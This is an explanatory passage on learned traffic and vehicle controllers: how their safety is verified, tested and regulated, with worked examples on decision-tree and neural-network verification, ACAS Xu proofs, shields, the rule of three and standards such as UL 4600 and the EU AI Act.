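In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) found that a single automated car in one of a road's four lanes reduced variations in speed in dense traffic. The car used an explicit feedback formula, so the test doesn't show whether a learned controller would smooth traffic better.

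### Learned traffic signals

Research has focused mainly on traffic signals, but there is little evidence of learned control on real streets. Chen and colleagues found no deployed system in 2022 and listed inaccurate vehicle detectors and unreliable communication between junctions among the obstacles. One exception since then is Traffic-R1, a language model that Zou and colleagues say already controls working signals.

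In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) describe several remaining obstacles to field use. They point out that many studies use simplified signal phases and test a policy only on the kind of traffic it trained on. Their own policy controls one simulated junction with all eight standard phases, and a mask enforces the minimum green and clearance times. The policy reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel, compared with well-tuned signals that respond to detectors.

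A policy trained on one pattern of journeys also worked well on similar patterns, but less well on very different ones. Training on varied patterns solved this problem in simulation. A real junction can have the same problem when a nearby road closes or a new shopping centre opens.

### Which decisions have reached the road

Learned policies have set speed limits on a public road for at least a year, and others have controlled how cars follow one another during a supervised trial. If the developers' account is correct, learned policies also choose phases at working traffic signals. In each case, something other than the policy can prevent a crash. Drivers can brake regardless of the posted limit, the supervising driver can take over, and a separate device in the signal cabinet normally prevents conflicting green lights.

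Cars that learn together to merge or cross a junction depend much more directly on one another's actions, and their policies still run mostly in simulators and laboratories. In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues cite a test with model-sized vehicles on a roundabout, in which adding random disturbances during training shortened travel times by 5%. For aircraft, the closest equivalents are groups of small Crazyflie drones flown under controlled conditions.

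## What can show that a system is safe enough before it is used?

Unlike the systems on Interstate 24, a car that uses a learned policy to cross junctions has no backup unless its designer adds one, so someone has to show before its first journey that it is safe enough. The evidence can be a mathematical proof about the policy, a record of tests, or compliance with rules that an authority already accepts.

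### Checking a decision tree

A verification program checks a policy against a rule that forbids certain actions for certain inputs. For car A, the rule might be "do not accelerate if B is in the junction and A is less than 15 metres away". In a decision tree, each leaf covers one range of inputs, such as "A's distance is over 12 metres". The program checks every leaf that outputs "accelerate" to see whether its range overlaps the forbidden one. Here the ranges overlap between 12 and 15 metres, so the program returns an example, such as a distance of 13 metres, and an engineer can correct the threshold. Small trees have few leaves, so this check is fast.

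In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, which copies a neural network's policy into a decision tree that is easier to verify. They also proved properties of whole runs, showing that one tree can never lose a toy game based on Pong and that another stabilises a pole on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they imitated, but each controlled a single agent in a very simple environment.

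Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach to driving in *Can you trust your autonomous car?*. They trained a policy to keep safety distances and then extracted a decision tree from it. They report that the tree was safer than the network, and prove that the learned and extracted policy avoids all catastrophic events if the system's dynamics are linear. Real steering is only approximately linear. For a car driving at 10 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees to the lane, a linear model predicts a sideways speed of 5.24 metres per second, while the true value is 5. The difference is negligible at small angles, but the proof does not account for it.

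### Checking a neural network

A neural network has no leaves to go through, so the program has to work with its equations. Suppose a tiny network receives $x$, B's distance from the junction in tens of metres, and calculates

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,2x-0.6),\qquad y=h_1-h_2-0.2.$$

Car A accelerates if $y$ is positive and brakes otherwise. A must brake whenever B is within 10 metres, so $y$ must be zero or negative for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Testing a hundred values of $x$ would leave the values between them unchecked.

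An exact solver considers two cases for each neuron, one in which its output is zero and one in which it is positive:

- If both outputs are zero, $y=-0.2$.
- If only $h_2$ is positive, $x$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and $y=0.4-2x$ lies between −0.6 and −0.2.
- If both are positive, $y=-0.6$.
- $h_1$ can't be positive alone, because $x$ would have to be above 0.5 and below 0.3.

Since $y$ is negative in every case, the rule holds for all values of $x$. However, the number of cases doubles with each neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has about $2\times10^{90}$ of them. A good solver can rule out most cases without examining them, but the computing time still grows exponentially in the worst case (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*).

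A second method calculates only bounds. In the example, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1.4, so $y$ can't be higher than 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. This bound is positive, so it doesn't settle the question. It is too high because it combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, which never occur together. The program then splits the range of $x$ into smaller pieces. The upper bound is −0.2 for $x$ from 0 to 0.5, and −0.1 both from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. All three bounds are negative, which proves the rule. In the comparisons that Marzari and colleagues review, methods based on bounds were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

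If a rule fails, some programs map all the inputs that lead to a forbidden action, which helps engineers decide where the policy needs more training or a shield. On one aircraft task, an exact map took an hour and 46 minutes. A method based on sampling covered 90.5% of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%, but its result is only probably correct.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

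Much of this research uses an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, as its test case. The system advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". Its rules were first stored in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and receives the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and both speeds.

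*Reluplex* (2017) presents an exact solver and applies it to these networks. The table shows some of the results.

| Rule | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never report "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | 42 | Holds in all | 8 hours |
| Advise a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
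| Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Holds in 41, unfinished in 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option in similar situations | 36 | Holds in 1, fails in 35 | 23 hours |
| After a weak left turn and with a large vertical separation, advise only "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

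The last failure was a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. They considered the other 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. For those failures, the rule was stricter than necessary. A rule can also be too weak, so that a network proven to satisfy it may still be unsafe.

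The solver itself can make errors. It uses rounded numbers to save time and checks the accumulated rounding error, but *Reluplex* states that this check does not guarantee a correct result.

### One correct decision is not a safe flight

All of these rules concern a single run of a network. The first ensures that an aircraft turns if an intruder is approaching from directly ahead, but not that it turns early enough or that the network won't advise the opposite a second later. To prove that no collision follows, a program has to account for the aircraft's motion and every later decision. Researchers call this closed-loop verification.

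In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) work backwards from collisions. They start with all the states in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and no longer separated vertically. They use the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then run the networks on those earlier states to check whether the advice would have led to the collision. They repeat this step until no earlier states remain, which proves that the system is safe, or until they reach a starting state in which the aircraft are more than 18 kilometres apart, which means that a collision is possible.

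There are infinitely many states, so the method rounds positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network. Rounding lets it handle networks of any size, but a proof then covers only the system with rounded inputs. When a proof failed, Bak and Tran used finer rounding until they found flights in which the original networks also caused a collision. The networks were therefore unsafe even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, the rounded system was provably safe.

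Other programs work forwards and calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach. To keep the calculation manageable, they make the region slightly too large at each step. If it grows by 5% per step, an uncertainty of 10 centimetres becomes 13 metres after 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving, and the program can no longer rule out a collision. Marzari and colleagues report that closed-loop methods don't yet have a standard set of test problems, so they are hard to compare.

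### Why separate proofs are not enough for a team

Suppose a program has proved that neither of two cars will enter a junction while the other is inside. Both cars can still enter at the same moment and collide without either policy breaking its rule.

Marzari and colleagues define the verification of a cooperative team agent by agent, so the team fails if any agent can break the rule. Programs can then check all the agents in parallel, which saves a great deal of time. The researchers leave open when separate checks are enough to guarantee that the whole team is safe. Separate checks are not enough at the junction unless a shield or a fixed order has already turned the joint rule into one rule per car.

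Checking all the agents together quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025), a standard joint check handled a simple gambling game with 23 agents, which has about 100 million states, but ran out of memory with 24. A method for agents that take turns handled more than 100 agents. This method might suit the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24, which also choose their limits in order, but not cars that move at the same time.

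Garg and colleagues point out that the number of agents and the links between them can change during operation, so a proof for ten cars may no longer apply when an eleventh arrives. They also note that messages can be late, wrong or malicious, and that methods developed for a single agent usually don't account for this.

Agents with a memory are even harder to check. Two cars may receive the same observation but act differently because of what they observed before. A checking program would have to consider every memory the agent could really have, but including impossible ones leads to false alarms. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem with probabilities instead of full proofs.

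### A drone team checked in pairs

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) comes closest to verifying a complete MARL system. Its simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange short messages and try to reach three targets together. The researchers trained the drones with a version of MAPPO and fitted a decision tree to each drone's network. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases. The researchers then used the program PRISM to calculate how likely various events are when the trees control the drones.

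To keep the calculation small, PRISM examines two drones at a time, while the others follow behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The probability of any collision is at most the sum over all pairs:

$$P(\text{any collision})\le\sum_{i<j}P(i\text{ and }j\text{ collide}).$$

A joint calculation was still possible for three drones and gave an exact result of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% for the sum. Five drones had a collision probability of 0.3% per run, below the researchers' limit of 1%. The calculation took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It missed the target of reaching all three destinations in at least half of the runs.

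Farooq and Iqbal derive an upper limit on the networks' collision probability, but it is useless in practice, and they do not claim it as a guarantee. If a tree and its network disagree in a share ε of decisions, the network's collision probability can exceed the tree's by up to $H\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps. With ε = 0.021 and $H$ = 200, $H\varepsilon$ is 4.2, which places no limit on the network's collision probability because no probability can exceed 1.

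The margin for seven drones is also smaller than the researchers suggest. They calculate a collision probability of 0.41%, but each of the 21 pairs of drones could add an error of 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 in total. The probability could therefore be as high as 2.09%, whereas the researchers write that it would remain well below 1%.

The researchers therefore also simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This simulation is arguably better evidence about the networks than the calculation, because it doesn't depend on the trees or on the estimated behaviour of the other drones. The calculation would be more valuable if the trees controlled the drones, but each tree contains about 1,800 tests, too many for anyone to read in full. The grid also leaves out some dangers, since two drones count as colliding only if they end up in the same cell,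 not if they swap cells.

### Verifying the shield instead of the policy

A designer can avoid most of these problems by proving that the shield or filter is safe. Nobody then has to verify the network, because the proof holds whatever the network outputs. Yang and Yoshida use PRISM in this way for agents with local shields. PRISM assumes nothing about the agents' policies and calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision over all the choices that the shields permit. In their example with two agents that observe nothing, both probabilities are zero, and so is the probability that a shield runs out of permitted actions.

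This check has to cover all the agents' states together, so it has the same size problem as other joint checks. Xu and colleagues' proof for their braking filter applies to any number of cars because it relies on a mathematical argument instead of a search through all states. Learned barrier functions could offer the same protection, but someone has to verify them first. Marzari and colleagues describe recent work on this and conclude that such methods shift the work of verification but do not eliminate it.

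### What a test without collisions proves

A proof can't show that the brakes work as assumed or that radio messages arrive on time. Developers therefore also need tests, and they need to know how much evidence of safety a test without collisions provides.

Suppose a system has an unknown rate of $r$ collisions per kilometre, and collisions happen independently of one another. The probability of driving $d$ kilometres without a collision is then $e^{-rd}$. A rate is hard to reconcile with a collision-free test if it would produce such a test less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore where

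$$e^{-rd}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\ln 20}{d}\approx\frac{3}{d}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $d$ kilometres without a collision, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/d$.

Xu and colleagues' filtered cars drove 115 simulated kilometres through a roundabout without a collision. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on their collision rate is 3/115, or about 0.026 per kilometre, so the test can't exclude a rate of one collision every 38 kilometres. The cars made 1,264 trips in total, so the test also can't exclude a rate of one collision every 421 trips.

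Human drivers crash far less often than that. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that police reported about 6.1 million crashes in the United States in 2023, or roughly one for every 850,000 kilometres driven. To show with 95% confidence that a system crashes less often, its developers would need about 2.6 million kilometres without such a crash. A hundred cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would take 85 days to cover that distance. If there is one crash during the test, the required distance rises to 4 million kilometres.

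The same test is hardly possible for deaths. The agency counted 40,901 deaths in 2023, about one per 128 million kilometres. The system would therefore have to drive 383 million kilometres without a fatal crash, which would take the same hundred cars 35 years.

These calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, so strictly speaking, the count of kilometres restarts from zero after a software update to any of the learning agents. They also assume that the kilometres are independent of one another. Ten cars in the same simulated traffic jam experience much the same situation, so they provide less evidence than ten cars in ten different places.

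In simulation, developers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. An optimisation program varies starting positions, speeds and delays to bring the cars as close together as possible. Garg and colleagues explain that some of these searches would find every failure if they could run for ever, but most are better suited to testing than to proof. With many agents, there are far more combinations to search, since the number of agents and the links between them can also vary. The share of collisions in such a search is not a crash rate for the road, because the program is designed to find difficult cases.

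For a system with a safety proof, testing the proof's assumptions is often more useful than counting crashes. The braking filter assumes that every car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Engineers can measure cars' braking thousands of times, on wet and dry roads, without any dangerous encounters.

### Traffic signals already have an independent guard

Authorities accept new signal timings without a proof of the software that chose them, because other components enforce the most important rules. When a learned policy selects a new phase, the signal controller first inserts a yellow light and then a short interval in which all directions have red. Engineers often calculate these clearance times with the formulas

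$$Y=t+\frac{v}{2a},\qquad R=\frac{W+L}{v},$$

where $t$ is the driver's reaction time, $v$ the approach speed, $a$ a comfortable deceleration, $W$ the width of the junction and $L$ the length of a vehicle. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the yellow light lasts 3.3 seconds. A car 6 metres long needs 1.9 seconds to clear a junction 20 metres wide. The policy can't shorten either interval.

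Chen and colleagues describe two systems with such built-in limits. SURTRAC, an adaptive signal system already in use, treats safety limits as fixed inputs. LemgoRL, a simulated German junction, uses rules taken from real signal controllers to correct the learned policy's choices.

The second safeguard is the conflict monitor, a separate device in the signal cabinet. It measures the voltage at the lamps, so it responds to the lights that drivers see, even if they differ from the software's commands. A card in the device lists which green lights may be on together. If two conflicting green lights are on for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and switches the junction to flashing lights. Newer models can also detect a yellow light that is too short.

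The monitor works much like a shield in hardware, with flashing lights as its fallback, but it acts only after the forbidden combination has appeared. It also checks only one junction, so it can't prevent a queue from blocking the next one. Nor can it prevent a driver from running a red light.

This protection works just as well when a hundred neighbouring signals learn together, because conflicting greens always occur at the same junction, which one agent controls. Two cars approaching a junction without signals have no equivalent device, because the danger comes from the combined actions of two separate vehicles.

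The effect of a new timing plan on crashes is harder to establish in advance. Chen and colleagues note that authorities often study past crashes, so crashes have to happen first. Traffic engineers also use accident modification factors, statistical estimates of how much a particular change reduces the crash rate. Chen and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning work that used these factors.

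### Cars need a safety case

For cars, no single test or proof is enough for approval. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a preliminary international specification for AI in road vehicles. It complements the older standards on faulty electronics (ISO 26262) and on hazards that arise without any fault (ISO 21448). Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, justify their choice of training and test data, and monitor the component in use.

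UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, now in its third edition (2023). It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A developer might claim that the car always keeps enough distance to stop, and support this with the proof for the filter, brake measurements and tests of the radio link. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a particular type of algorithm. Compliance is voluntary, as American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

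UN Regulation No. 157 is binding in countries that apply it. Since 2021 it has allowed approval of cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision, at first only up to 60 kilometres per hour. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 and allowed lane changes. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An approval body audits the manufacturer's safety processes and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. A UN working party has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which also relies on a safety case.

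The regulation also requires the car to record when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Investigators can therefore establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The records don't include the observations, the messages from other cars or the action that the policy originally proposed, so investigators can't rerun a decision from them alone.

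All three documents assess a vehicle or product, with other road users as part of its surroundings. None is designed for a group of policies that learned together. A manufacturer could include cooperation with other cars in a safety case, but the argument would depend on software that competitors can change.

### Aircraft can carry an unverified function

Aviation rules traditionally require developers to trace every part of a program back to a requirement, which is impossible for the parameters of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore published separate guidance on machine learning. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. It applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, which use fixed sets of data. It leaves reinforcement learning to later guidance, so it does not cover a drone policy trained with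 MAPPO.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard revised in 2021, describes run-time assurance, which avoids this problem. A simple, thoroughly checked monitor supervises a complex function that nobody can fully verify. If the aircraft approaches a safety limit, the monitor switches to a recovery function, such as a turn away from the ground. Like model predictive shielding, this arrangement doesn't require a proof that the learned policy itself is safe.

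Safety then depends on the recovery function. For a single aircraft near the ground, a climb may always be safe. In a group of air taxis that can't stop, a turn that avoids one neighbour may lead towards another, as happened in Choi and colleagues' simulations. The standard describes the architecture for one aircraft and doesn't resolve conflicts between several recovery functions.

### The EU AI Act treats signals and cars differently

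The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The Act defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Speed-limit signs that warn drivers of a queue would probably meet this definition. A traffic signal policy is a less clear case, because an operator could argue that its failure causes only delays as long as the clearance times and the conflict monitor are independent of it.

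The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy and robustness. The system must also record events automatically, and the logs must normally be kept for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify every item to be stored, so a log could comply but lack information investigators need to reconstruct a joint decision.

Cars and drones fall largely under separate laws on vehicle approval and aviation. Most of the Act's duties don't apply to them directly, but the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

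In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

The Act has one provision that is directly relevant to systems with several agents. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release and, where relevant, analyze how they interact with other AI systems. The Act does not prescribe a method for this analysis, which starts only once the systems are in use.
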